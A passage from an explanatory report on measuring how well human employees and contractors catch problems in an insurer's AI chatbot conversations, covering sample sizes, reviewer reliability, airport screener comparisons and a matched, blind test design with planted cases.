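The observed gap of 20 points is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in forty tests, so the difference is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because the results are compatible with a true gap of 3 to 37 points.

A smaller decline is easy to miss. If a team's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, it misses twice as many cases as before, but a test with 40 cases before and 40 after would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, using the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

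(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

That means about 200 per group. The formula treats every answer as independent, so the insurer would need more if a few weak reviewers account for most of the misses.

Judging one person takes a lot of cases too. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. When the average score was above 90%, reaching that reliability took up to 189 images, because most screeners did too well to tell apart. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job, which took 214 images on average. By the same formula, ten images would give a reliability of only about 0.2, so the insurer shouldn't drop a reader for missing three cases out of ten.

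A bad miss should be dealt with right away, without waiting for 200 cases. If nobody on a shift escalates the disguised life insurance conversation, Marta should go through it with them that week.

### Separating the contract from time and access

Contracting may not have caused the 20-point gap between the employees and the contractors. The employees have worked on the system longer, can see more and may have had more training. Hiring the contractors as employees would not by itself change any of this.

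Airports allow a fairer comparison, because private screeners in the United States must meet the same hiring and training standards as federal ones and follow the same procedures. GAO compared the 16 airports that used private screeners with the average for airports of a similar type. On fictional images, the private screeners did better than average in about half the comparisons. GAO warned that checkpoint layout or the kind of travellers using a checkpoint could also explain differences, and the government kept the size of the gaps secret. The mixed results give no sign that private screeners are consistently worse under the same rules.

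A better design for AI oversight would pair each contractor with an employee who has had the same training and spent about the same time on the system. Everyone would judge the same planted cases, and the scorer wouldn't know who gave which answer. For each reviewer, the software would show relevant incident records beside a random half of all conversations, real and planted, so that seeing records wouldn't reveal that a case was planted. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of cases caught.

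| | New, without records | New, with records | Long-serving, without records | Long-serving, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 71% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Contractors | 70% | 79% | 81% | 90% |

Contractors do almost as well as employees in every column, even though comparing long-serving employees who have records with new contractors who don't gives the same 20-point gap as before. Giving the new contractors records would close 9 points of that gap, and time on the system accounts for the other 11. If contractors were instead 10 points behind in every column, the cause would more likely be the contract or something that comes with it, such as lower pay or fear of reporting a problem.

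Matching can't remove every difference. Contractors who stay for two years may be the ones the vendor thought worth keeping, which would make experience look more valuable than it is. Following the same people for a year would help, since the insurer could see whether each of them improved.

The insurer is also too small for the full design, because only three of its employees read conversations. Several companies could pool their results, perhaps through a shared vendor. On its own, the insurer can still test whether access to the records helps the vendor's fourteen readers. If they catch 70% of cases without the records, detecting a rise to 80% takes about 300 answers with the records and 300 without, or 43 from each reader. At two planted cases per reader per day, that takes about a month. If each reader gets through 60 conversations a day, about 3% would be tests, which is within the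 range airports use. Readers may compare notes, so the insurer should vary the details of the cases from one reader to the next.
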